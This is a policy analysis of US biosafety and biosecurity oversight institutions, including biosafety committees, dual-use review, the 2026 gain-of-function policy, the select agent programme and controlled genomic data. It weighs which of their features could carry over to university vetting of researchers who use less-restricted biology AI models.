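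Hammond needed months of letters to find out whether committees were meeting. Anyone can now check this for one university in a few minutes, and a developer could read a year of minutes before adding an institution to its list of trusted sponsors. It would be useful to know, for example, if the committee had approved 60 projects without asking a question about any of them. However, minutes can lack detail, and institutions may redact them. A well-completed template shows that the committee met but gives only a rough idea of how carefully anyone read the papers.

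NIH is also rewriting the rules that govern the committees. It launched the Biosafety Modernization Initiative on 9 September 2025 (NIH, 2025) and received more than 200 comments before writing a draft policy. It published the draft on 19 August 2026 (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026) and accepted comments until 19 October. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the current Guidelines will remain in force until at least April 2027.

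NIH (2026) sets the main changes side by side in a summary for institutions.

| | Current NIH Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids | Laboratory work that may endanger human health and involves human pathogens, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, toxins, or prions |
| What the institution files | A registration of its committee, with yearly updates | A signed assurance that NIH must approve, valid for up to four years |
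| Approval by one member or a small group | Forbidden | Permitted for listed kinds of lower-risk work |
| Incident reports | Available through a freedom of information request | Posted on the institution's website |

The change in the third row would allow, for lower-risk work, reviews much like the expedited ones that counted as violations in the early surveys. This is sensible if it gives the full committee more time for dangerous projects. Biosafety professionals have been discussing the same trade-off, and their professional association, ABSA International (2026), surveyed them in 2025 and 2026 on subjects including how to streamline oversight of well-understood, low-risk research.

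Like the warranties in OpenAI's contract, the signed assurance is a promise by someone with authority that the institution follows the rules. But NIH would have to approve the assurance, and could restrict or withdraw its approval. The institution would also have to disclose whether an outside company runs its committee. Even if one does, NIH's *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026) would require the institution that did the research to post incident reports on its own website.

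The draft's treatment of near-misses would be worth copying for AI access. Institutions could report them confidentially to a new national data centre, and NIH would not use the reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule for minor breaches, such as a shared login that nobody misused.

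The draft covers research in laboratory settings, which it defines as containment facilities, so it would not bring computational biology under the committee's review. It mentions artificial intelligence as one way to help design an organism that doesn't exist in nature. If the standard biosafety manual had no containment recommendation for such an organism, NIH would have to decide on the containment before the committee could approve the work. By then, someone would be ready to build the organism and would have finished consulting the AI model about its design.

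The wider federal policy of July 2026 on high-risk biology similarly does not cover purely computational work unless an "entity of concern" is involved, as Wain-Hobson, a regular essayist for the advocacy group Biosafety Now, explains in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. A university that asked its committee to review AI access would therefore go beyond what NIH requires or proposes to require.

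The draft lets institutions give their committees extra duties, which could include vetting researchers for access to AI. Most committees in the 2019 survey already reviewed biological hazards that NIH didn't require them to. So far, AI has come up as a tool for handling applications instead. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI* discusses how scientists and committees might use AI tools to prepare or review applications, so a committee could end up using one model to help decide who gets access to another.

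### What a committee could say about an AI user

A university might ask its biosafety committee whether the doctoral student who designs altered viral proteins on a computer should have access to a less-restricted model. The committee would have to assess the same five things as anyone else vetting her: her identity, affiliation, purpose, competence and later conduct.

A biosafety committee is best prepared to judge competence, although committees now mostly assess whether researchers can handle dangerous material safely. Judging whether a student would recognize a dangerous protein design takes a computational biologist, whom a committee could appoint as a member or consult when necessary.

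Biosafety committees have broadened their expertise before. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, surveyed committee chairs in 1987 and found that the committees represented more scientific disciplines than when they were first formed. A large research university could easily find a suitable expert, but at a small college the only computational biologist might be the supervisor of the student seeking access.

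The committee can partly assess why a scientist wants access. If the scientist has an approved laboratory project, the committee already has a description of the organisms and experiments, and it could ask for one more page on what the AI model is for. A request to use the model on a virus outside the project would stand out. This check would be quick and close to work the committee already does.

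The student has no laboratory project, so the committee would have nothing to compare her request with. It could ask her supervisor to write a description, but the supervisor wants her to have the model. Even with a full protocol, the committee could only confirm that the stated purpose makes scientific sense, and a competent liar would write a protocol that passed this check.

Checking identity and affiliation is a poor use of the committee's time, because the personnel office and the registrar already have the records. The committee's own lists would also go out of date. Under the draft policy, an approval could last up to three years. In the group of 20 where six people leave each year, 18 people would have left by the time a three-year approval expired. A student's departure rarely changes the biosafety risk, so the committee might not hear about it until then.

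Biosafety committees have some experience monitoring researchers after approval, but not with the kind of evidence needed to monitor AI use. Biosafety officers inspect labs, and committees review accidents and check that approved projects keep to their conditions. These checks can reveal an unlocked freezer or an unapproved virus, but committees can't see what a student asks an AI model unless the developer or the university gives them the records.

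Institutional biosafety committees could be useful when a developer already has a suspicion. The developer might notice, for example, that a vaccine researcher has begun asking how a virus evades immunity. Her supervisor could explain the questions but isn't a neutral witness. A virologist on the committee could compare them with her approved work and say whether they fit it. That is a scientific judgement and doesn't require the committee to predict anyone's behaviour.

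If OpenAI expects a report within 24 hours, a university can't wait for the committee's next scheduled meeting. The draft NIH policy would also require notice of serious incidents within 24 hours, so universities will need somebody who can respond on a weekend anyway. The chair or biosafety officer could handle the first response and tell the other members later.

Approving everyone in advance would take much more of the committee's time. Discussing each of a university's 500 users for ten minutes would take about 83 hours of meetings. Reviewing only the 50 who do the most sensitive work would take a little over eight hours, which a committee with good staff could manage over a year. Even then, the members would be judging users' honesty with no training in doing so and no access to background checks.

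IBCs must publicly post the minutes of all their meetings, so a committee that approved users of a less-restricted biology model at its ordinary meetings would have to publish their names or redact them. If the names were public, a thief would know whose login to steal. Publication could also expose scientists who already worry about harassment or funding cuts because of what they study. Redacting the names would protect them but prevent outsiders from checking whether the committee had approved the right people.

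## Institutional review of dual-use research in the United States

Biosafety committees mostly consider accidents. For deliberate misuse, the US government relies on a second local body, the institutional review entity, which assesses dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results or methods someone could also use to cause harm. Its members have to consider how a hostile reader could use a colleague's work, which is closer to the judgement an AI developer wants from a university. But they assess projects rather than researchers, and the government has changed its mind several times about how much to trust them.

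### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of result

A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for dual-use research among the projects they funded. A second policy, published in 2014 and in force from September 2015, gave institutions most of this work. It applied to 15 pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu, and to seven kinds of result, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment.

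The principal investigator had to tell the institution about any project with one of the 15 agents and assess whether it might produce one of the seven results. The review entity, a committee of at least five people, then decided whether the work was worrying enough to need a plan for reducing the risk. An institution could use its biosafety committee as the review entity. Members had to step aside from reviewing projects they were involved in or had a direct financial interest in. If the work needed a plan, the institution notified the funder within 30 days and sent it a draft within 90.

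The list of agents made the principal investigator's first step easy, since scientists know whether they work with anthrax, but the list could omit a dangerous pathogen. In 2017, the federal health department added its own review for research expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The funding agency had to identify these proposals and refer them to the department, so the department might never learn of an experiment that a university funded itself.

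### The hybrid coronavirus in Boston

Both gaps mattered in October 2022, when Boston University researchers posted a preprint about a hybrid, or chimeric, coronavirus. They had put the Omicron variant's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, onto the original 2020 strain to test whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. In mice engineered to be highly susceptible, the original strain killed every animal, the hybrid killed 80%, and Omicron killed none.

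Some newspapers reported that the university had created a deadlier virus. The university replied that the hybrid was less lethal than the strain it started from. Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron instead and pointed out that it kept much of Omicron's ability to evade existing immunity. Both comparisons were correct, and the federal rules didn't make clear which strain to use as the baseline.

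The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the work. The 2014 policy didn't require a dual-use review because the COVID-19 virus wasn't among the 15 agents it covered.

Emily Erbelding, a division director at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds such research, told the news site STAT that neither the grant applications nor the progress reports had made these experiments clear. She said NIAID would have wanted to discuss them in advance and decide whether to refer them to the health department. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to disclose them, and that NIAID's money had only helped develop the tools.

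The dispute ended quietly. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the study in January 2023, and NIH doesn't appear to have announced any penalty.

The university and the city commission probably both approved the work because local review mostly concerned whether the lab could contain the virus, and the lab may well have been able to. Favoritism toward the university's own professors would not easily explain the commission's approval, since the commission had no grants to protect. The health department was responsible for considering whether anyone should make such a virus at all, but the question never reached it.

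### A rewrite that lasted a year

In January 2023, GAO reported on the health department's framework for enhanced pathogens. The framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such pathogens, but it set no standard for what was reasonable to anticipate. GAO concluded that researchers and funders could interpret the phrase subjectively and inconsistently, and recommended that the department write a standard. To make this central review more transparent, GAO also wanted the department to share more about who sat on its review group and how they applied the criteria.

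A federal biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2023), also criticized the framework, but for giving investigators and institutions too small a role in identifying, reviewing and overseeing the research. The Boston case supports this criticism, because the people who knew most about the experiment had no clear duty to flag it.

OSTP, the White House science office, replaced all the earlier policies with a single one in May 2024. It covered far more agents and sorted experiments into two categories. Experiments in the more dangerous category, which covered enhanced pandemic pathogens, needed review by a federal department as well as by the institution. NIH planned to make principal investigators and other senior researchers assess their own work against both categories, and to require any institution that did such research to have a review entity and a named contact. COGR, an association of research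 universities, objected that the policy "vastly expands" the list of agents and experiments and places substantial new burdens on researchers and committees.

Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also moved to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes often happen naturally, and the controversy is about those that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

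When NIH began terminating or suspending projects in June 2025, it refused to consider exceptions, but it still relied on institutions to review their own research and identify the affected work. The replacement policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

### Who decides what under the 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents and covers research with any biological agent. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes are much the same as in the older policies and include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or able to evade vaccines. Research that only might produce such an outcome is called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research,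 and an agency can fund it after an outside review.

Most of the review process still starts in the laboratory, although NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the new reviews as "independent, top-down assessments".

| Judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a proposal is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research | The PI, who attests to the answer in writing |
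| Whether the application is accurate and truthful | A contact whom the institution appoints |
| What the risks and benefits of a flagged project are | The local review entity and the PI, together |
| Whether a flagged project stays clear of the ban | A federal review body recommends, and the funding agency decides |
| Whether a funded project follows its safety plan | The local review entity, at least once a year |
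| Whether a PI who answered "no" was right | The funding agency, for proposals it might fund; the federal body can also audit a sample |

The federal body has power over the cases that matter most, but it depends on somebody flagging them. The policy provides two ways to find cases that nobody flagged. Funding agencies must look for risky proposals that PIs and institutions missed, and the body may randomly audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. If it audited the full 25%, a lab that gave one false "no" a year for four years would have about a 68% chance of being audited at least once. The body may audit far fewer, but even a small random sample would be a real change, because NIH has told reporters that it doesn't audit biosafety committees at all. An AI developer could run similar audits with little effort by asking a university for the files on a few randomly chosen users.

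Boston University could no longer rely on the argument that it had paid for the work itself. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must now evaluate all its life-science research, regardless of who funds it. Each year, it must also tell its main federal funder about any non-federally funded research that is, or could be, dangerous gain-of-function research. A hybrid coronavirus that evades immunity would probably fall into that category. But an annual report could arrive months after the experiment, and Erbelding had wanted a conversation beforehand.

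The policy also defines the "potential" for a bad outcome, which partly answers GAO. Relevant experts would have to expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Committees could still disagree about whether a 2% chance is trivial. The wording on safety plans is confusing. Agencies may fund potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review, yet the policy defines the required safety plan as "not a plan on how to allow" such research.

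*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. Many scientists disagree. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. Wain-Hobson defends the flexible approach to borderline research, arguing that no list can anticipate everything biologists will come up with. The old list supports his argument, since it missed the virus behind the worst pandemic in a century. The drawback is that a PI now has to make a prediction about the research, whereas under the 2014 policy the first step was to check whether the lab was using a listed agent.

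The new system is not fully running yet. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses 120 days, which put the deadline at 17 November, and keeps flagged projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still had the guidance on its watchlist. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities and appoint their contacts.

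### Penalties that reach the professor

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may treat a violation by one grant recipient as a violation by the recipient's employer. The principal investigator can also lose funding and eligibility, whereas OpenAI requires indemnity only from the university.

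In every award, the recipient must confirm that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that this could expose institutions to liability for false statements under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. On a $3 million grant, that could mean $9 million plus fines. The Act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, so a lab technician who knows that a PI lied has a financial reason to come forward, and no AI developer's contract offers anything similar.

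A PI whose project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. PIs can be punished for failing to recognize the problem as well as for hiding it. Some will respond by flagging everything, which would overload the federal body with harmless proposals. Others may avoid whole subjects, and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports warnings that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

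### What happens to computational work

In 2024, the White House encouraged institutions to oversee computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin, though it did not require them to review purely computational biology. That guidance would have been a natural starting point for a university deciding who should use a less-restricted AI model.

The 2026 policy replaces the 2024 one and drops its encouragement to institutions. Instead, OSTP will convene a group of federal agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the policy refers to the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects.

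Under the policy, purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, is "not prohibited" unless it involves an entity of concern, meaning a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a risk. This wording does not exempt the research from review. Institutions must evaluate all their life-science research, which the policy defines to include bioinformatics, so a cautious university might send computational projects to its review entity. The review would probably be short, because the definition of dangerous research requires a biological agent, and a design in a file isn't one.

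The PI could truthfully answer "no" for the doctoral student who designs altered viral proteins on a computer. If her collaborator only produced the proteins on their own, his work would probably stay outside the policy too. But if he put an altered protein into a live virus to see whether antibodies still recognized it, the virus might evade immunity, and the PI on that proposal would have to flag the experiment even though the protein was designed on a computer.

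The funder would then learn the student's name if she had contributed substantially to the science, because PIs must list key personnel, paid or unpaid, and report changes. The PI must also ensure that laboratory staff, including those of collaborating partners, have proper training and oversight. This duty covers outside collaborators better than an invitation to a shared workspace does. But the funding agency mainly checks the listed names for foreign people and institutions of concern working outside the United States, and wouldn't assess whether the student was trustworthy.

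The policy makes one outright distinction in computational biology, based on who is involved. If two federally funded teams ran the same software on the same virus, but only one worked abroad with a listed institution, only that team would be breaking the rules. Feldman and colleagues use similar reasoning when they argue that it is easier to judge a user than a design.

### Can a university judge work that it profits from?

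Research grants pay salaries and contribute to a university's overheads, and papers in leading journals attract students and donors. A committee that blocks a project costs its employer money and may annoy a senior colleague. These pressures can affect decisions even if no member is corrupt, for example if members give a well-known professor the benefit of the doubt in a close case.

The 2026 policy requires institutions to ensure that review entity members have no conflicts of interest with the research they review. That would exclude a co-author but presumably not a colleague who works nearby, and it can't remove the interest of the university that employs them all. A biosafety committee must have at least two members from outside the institution, whereas the policy only encourages review entities to include local people. The committee also writes its assessment together with the principal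 investigator, which tends to favor the researcher.

The penalties discourage universities from playing down risks. As an invented example, suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal life-science money and could win a $3 million grant by playing down a risk. A five-year ban on federal life-science funding would cost it $1 billion, so the gamble makes financial sense only if the chance of the full penalty is below 0.3%. A university may reasonably doubt that any agency would ban it for five years over one project. Even so, the potential loss is much larger than any an AI developer could impose by closing accounts.

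Local reviewers know things that outsiders don't. Experiments change as they proceed, and the person growing a virus is the most likely to notice that it has started behaving strangely. A federal panel that meets in Washington can't stop an experiment at short notice. It might also fail to distinguish a careful lab from a careless one with an equally good application.

Outside review is also slow. After the institution has prepared a full assessment, the federal body should finish its review within 90 days "to the extent practicable". Emergency reviews are supposed to take 30 days or less. Three months is tolerable for a large grant, but a student waiting for access to an AI model could lose most of a semester. Some projects that NIH flagged in mid-2025 may have been on hold for even longer, about 17 months. Much of that delay came from the government's difficulty in agreeing on rules, so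 it is weak evidence about how quickly reviewers work once the rules exist.

The federal body isn't completely independent either, because the agencies that fund the research set it up and have reasons to defend projects they chose. But its members must disclose their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and the body must report publicly on its recommendations each year. The policy doesn't require local committees to name their members or publish reports.

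The conflict-of-interest objection is strongest at the first step, when a principal investigator decides whether to flag a project. Local knowledge is also most useful at that step, and much of it would be lost if outsiders made the decision, so random audits are a better remedy. The case for outside reviewers is much stronger once someone has flagged a project. There should be few enough flagged projects to examine carefully, a mistake could affect people far from the university, and a national panel will soon have seen more of these projects than any one campus will.

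## Select agents: the institution registers, the government clears each person

Dual-use review assesses projects, but for the most dangerous pathogens the US government also checks the people involved. Federal law regulates the possession and use of certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents, such as Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and botulinum toxin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory must register with the program before holding a select agent, and the government must approve everyone who will have access.

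The current rule, in eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, forbids an institution to give anyone access without federal approval. A university can still turn away someone the government has approved. Feldman and colleagues, who cite the programme as a model for their proposal, are therefore only half right when they describe individual access decisions as taking place inside the institution.

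### How the programme divides the work

An institution registers for three years at a time. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Rhodes, 2007), GAO testimony to Congress, describes the process. The institution must state which agents it wants and for what purpose, supply a floor plan, list the people who will have access, and explain how it will keep everyone else out.

It must also name a Responsible Official, who makes sure the institution follows the rules. The job is more demanding than a signing official's because it continues after somebody signs the form. The Responsible Official has to know the regulations, get federal approval before certain experiments, and see that the laboratory fixes problems found in its annual inspections. A parallel rule for plant pathogens, reproduced in FindLaw's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, requires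 the Responsible Official to tell the government immediately when the institution ends someone's access, and to give the reasons. Without the reasons, a student who graduated would look the same on a list of closed accounts as one expelled for stealing samples.

Each person applies separately for an FBI security risk assessment. Under the plant rule, an approval lasts at most three years, and anyone the government turns down can appeal. The institution controls the doors, freezers and inventory day to day, and federal inspectors visit to check how well it does this.

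In its annual report for 2024, published in September 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program gave these figures:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 230, of which 36% were academic |
| People with an active risk assessment | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reports of releases | 273, none of which led to illness, death or spread outside the lab |
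| Reports of losses | 9, of which 8 were record-keeping problems and 1 was a loss the institution recovered |
| Thefts reported | 0 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

The 273 release reports come to more than one per institution. This is probably a good sign, because the programme depends on laboratories to report their own accidents, and a year with no reports would be more worrying.

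GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* criticized the programme for letting some federal agencies oversee their own laboratories, which could create a conflict of interest. Most universities don't have this problem because outsiders inspect them.

### What the FBI's check can find

The FBI screens for people whom federal law bars from having select agents. They include people with a conviction or pending charge for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and people in the country illegally. The law also bars most nationals of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. The government can also refuse people it suspects of links to terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

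This check can confirm who someone is and whether they appear in government records. It doesn't assess whether a project makes sense or a student is competent, and it can't identify someone with no record who is planning a crime.

The programme denied access to 18 people, or about one for every 500 of the 8,902 with an active assessment. The comparison is rough, because many of the 8,902 were checked in earlier years. The check may also keep out people who never apply because they know they would fail. The 18 weren't necessarily dangerous, since a ten-year-old fraud conviction can disqualify a technician who has no interest in hurting anybody.

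The FBI's check also works only if laboratories wait for the result before giving someone access. In *Utah Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017), the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) alleged that a laboratory had given access to someone who had not been cleared and who turned out to be legally barred from it. The laboratory paid $250,000 to settle. HHS OIG's *Michigan Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017) describes the same allegation against another laboratory, which had settled one day earlier for $55,000.

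Lapsed approvals are also a problem. HHS OIG's *Wisconsin Laboratory Agrees to Pay $30,000 for Allegedly Violating the Civil Monetary* (2022) describes an allegation that two people with access had no current clearance.

### Students, visitors and people who come to help

A doctoral student or a technician on a three-month contract needs the same federal approval as a professor to handle a select agent. A doctoral student who designs altered viral proteins on a computer would need no clearance, because she never handles the virus.

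The government defines access broadly. Under the 2005 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, people had access if they could carry, use or manipulate an agent, or if they could get hold of one. A student with a key to a freezer that held an agent therefore needed approval even if she never opened it.

Cleaners and repair workers can enter without clearance if an approved person stays with them and they do nothing with the agents. A cleared scientist visiting another registered laboratory can ask the government to share their approval with that laboratory for a set period. A Responsible Official can also ask the FBI to speed up its review. Accepted reasons include a public health emergency and a short visit by a "prominent researcher", but they are unlikely to cover a summer student.

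The escort rule is convenient but easy to apply too broadly. At Texas A&M University, colleagues treated a scientist as an escorted visitor although she was there to help with the experiment.

### The infection Texas A&M didn't report

In February 2006, the scientist helped researchers turn *Brucella* bacteria into an airborne mist inside a chamber. *Brucella* is a select agent that causes fever and fatigue and can infect the nervous system. She had a doctorate, directed another laboratory and knew how to run the chamber. But she usually worked with tuberculosis, and nobody had cleared or trained her to work with *Brucella*. She wore loose protective glasses, which were adequate for tuberculosis. According to Rhodes, investigators concluded that the bacteria entered her body through her eyes while she was cleaning the chamber.

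CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and noticed nothing, because she wasn't ill yet. More than six weeks after the experiment, she developed what her doctor took for flu. A state laboratory confirmed the real diagnosis in April, after she remembered the experiment. The university was supposed to report the exposure to CDC immediately but didn't.

GAO staff visited that November while studying the growth of high-containment laboratories. They asked a meeting of university officials whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key people who knew about her infection were there, but nobody mentioned it.

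The Sunshine Project, the watchdog group that had faxed biosafety committees for their minutes, learned of the infection by accident. CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* reports that the group was investigating laboratories that wanted to host a planned national biodefence facility. It asked Texas A&M for records, and in April 2007 the university told CDC about the infection, a year after the diagnosis.

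AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007) describes a CDC inspection on 16–18 April and an order on 20 April to stop all *Brucella* work. On 30 June, CDC extended the order to all select agent work at the university. It sent 18 investigators in late July and released a 21-page report at the end of August.

Besides one unreported infection, the investigators found that people without approval had gained access to select agents at least seven times, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). Three vials were missing. The university had run experiments that CDC hadn't approved, and its list of laboratory workers didn't match the government's. Its logs weren't a reliable record of who had been in the rooms.

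University officials said they had thought they only needed to report confirmed illnesses. But a state laboratory had confirmed the *Brucella* illness, and the university conceded that it should have reported it sooner.

The excuse is more reasonable for the other agent, the bacterium that causes Q fever. Blood tests showed raised antibodies in several workers, but one had recently worked in a laboratory in China where the bacterium was present, and another said they had been exposed years before. CDC thought the workers had been exposed at Texas A&M. The university decided to count an exposure only once someone had symptoms, and stopped reporting cases with raised antibodies alone. CDC officials told GAO that waiting for symptoms was unwise, but agreed that the definition of exposure needed to be clearer.

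### What made the university pay

In February 2008, Texas A&M agreed to pay a $1 million fine, then the largest ever for violations involving select agents. Most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, and the university had proposed $10,000 the previous September, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*.

The fine could have been much larger. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) quotes a government spokesman who counted more than a dozen violations, each carrying a fine of up to $500,000, for a possible total of over $6 million. Even that would have been about 1% of the $570 million the university spent on research each year, and the actual $1 million fine was less than 0.2%.

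The suspension probably hurt the university more than the fine did. Elsa Murano, its new president, said she had offered the large fine so that the laboratory could resume work sooner. The laboratory accounted for about 1% of research spending, or $5.7 million a year, so the suspension of nearly eight months held up roughly $3.7 million of research. Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project thought the publicity was a heavier penalty than the fine.

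HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins* lists the government's allegations, several of which name the Responsible Official. The government alleged, for example, that the official didn't know the regulations well enough and didn't get approval for the airborne experiments. Having a named official gave the government someone to question, but the university paid the fine from its research compliance funds and denied liability as part of the settlement.

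In 2006, Texas A&M had a named official, a legal duty to report and a recent federal inspection, yet the infection stayed secret for a year. Rhodes told Congress that federal oversight relied mostly on "self-policing", and that nobody knew whether Texas A&M was "the tip of the iceberg or the iceberg". The infection became public because an outsider could demand the university's records. A similar infection at a private university might never have come out, because private universities usually don't have to answer such requests. A request to CDC would have produced nothing, because nobody had told CDC about the Texas A&M infection.

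Although the reporting rule had failed, CDC's power to stop the work was effective once the agency learned of the problem. An AI developer can similarly cut off access to its model, but it also needs a way to detect problems without relying on the university to report them.

The case provides little evidence about catching malicious people. Nobody accused the infected scientist of wanting to misuse anything, and many people described her as competent and reliable. She would very likely have passed the FBI's check if she had gone through it. But she lacked training on *Brucella*, and her institution didn't take its own access list seriously.

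### Watching people the government has already cleared

In the autumn of 2001, anthrax spores sent through the US mail infected 22 people and killed five. Congress responded in 2002 with the law that requires laboratories to register and individuals to pass a government check. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland for two decades. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert with a legitimate job, and a search for criminal convictions wouldn't have stopped him.

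The government added a second layer of checks in 2012. A Federal Register rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), created Tier 1, a category for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or severe economic damage. An institution that holds a Tier 1 agent must assess people's suitability before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. In 2024, 52% of registered institutions, or about 120, held Tier 1 agents.

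The institution does this part itself because, unlike the FBI, it sees people every day. It must give staff a way to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. Before someone gets access, the institution might check their references and qualifications. Later, a supervisor might notice that the person has started working alone at odd hours or become unusually angry with their employer.

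These signs are weak. Plenty of doctoral students work alone at night, and many are unhappy. If monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of the 8,902 people with active assessments, institutions would have to investigate 89 innocent people, and there might be no attacker among the 8,902. People may also keep quiet about a drinking problem or a depressed friend if reporting it could end a career. A university that wants honest reports has to offer help and a way back to work, and even then it will miss someone who hides their plans well.

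Still, continuing checks can use information that doesn't exist on the day the FBI runs its search. They also give colleagues a way to report concerns. The programme referred 14 security-related matters to the FBI in 2024, though its published summary doesn't include their outcomes or how many began with a colleague's report.

### Whether the delay is worth it

Clearing each person takes time, and people with the shortest appointments lose the largest share of theirs. Suppose clearance takes six weeks. A student starting a five-year doctorate can spend that time reading and training on harmless strains, but a student on a ten-week visit loses more than half of it. A professor might reasonably stop taking summer students for that project. Nationals of the barred countries can't join it at all.

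The 2010 executive order behind Tier 1, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, acknowledges concerns that the cost and complexity of the rules could discourage research. It attributes part of the problem to federal agencies inspecting the same laboratories in different ways. The 2012 rule therefore added checks for Tier 1 and removed some other agents from the list.

It is hard to tell how much research the rules have prevented. The annual count of registered institutions doesn't show whether a laboratory gave up its select agents because of the paperwork or because its grant ran out. It also leaves out scientists who considered working on a select agent but chose an easier subject.

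The government's paperwork isn't especially slow. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. It tells laboratories about serious problems immediately.

For the worst pathogens, the delay seems justified, because a person who steals a vial of a Tier 1 agent has the pathogen itself, and fewer than 9,000 people nationwide have to go through the process. An AI model supplies only information, and far more people have a good reason to use one. Eighteen universities with 500 users each would have about as many people to clear as the entire select agent programme. FBI checks on all of them would be hard to justify for literature searches and data analysis. If each university sent only the 50 people who do the most sensitive work, nearly 180 universities would fit within a programme of the present size.

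### What would carry over to a hosted model

The double approval is the most useful feature to copy. The university would confirm that the doctoral student works there and has a real project, and somebody else would check her before her account opened. A developer could do a limited version of the second check alone by verifying her identity and looking for her name on public sanctions lists. It couldn't search criminal or intelligence records as the FBI does. The government would have to run that search, which would take a new legal arrangement.

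The developer could also require a Responsible Official with more duties than the named lead in OpenAI's contract. That person should promptly report when someone's access ends and the reason, as the plant rule requires. The identity check could remain valid for three years, but the university would have to confirm each user's project more often.

A hosted model is clearly easier to inspect than a laboratory. CDC's inspectors came to Texas A&M within two weeks of the exposure but had no way of knowing about it. A developer can monitor the use of its model as it happens, without waiting for a visit or a report.

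The developer would still need to compare its list of users with the university's, a check that Texas A&M failed. Even then, it couldn't tell when someone had borrowed a login. The developer should define access as broadly as the select agent rules do, so that anyone who can open a shared workspace counts as a user.

Developers could also borrow the programme's approach to penalties. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sorts violations by how serious they are and explains which ones can lead to an immediate stop. With a similar scale, universities would know in advance which breaches could end their access. Developers could also publish yearly totals of people checked, refused and suspended, so that outsiders could see whether the vetting ever turned anyone away.

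Transfer controls would be much harder to reproduce for scientific AI, because the student can email a protein design to her collaborator without asking anyone. The government has to authorize a shipment of a select agent before it leaves, and a Missouri company paid $110,000 to settle allegations that included three unauthorized transfers.

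## Controlled genomic data: the institution signs, collaborators apply separately

An emailed protein design is more like a data file than a vial of bacteria, and the US government already controls who can pass on one kind of sensitive data file. NIH runs dbGaP, a database of genetic and health information from people who volunteered for medical studies. Scientists need permission to download the files because someone might still work out whose DNA they contain, even though codes replace the names, and because many volunteers agreed only to certain kinds of research.

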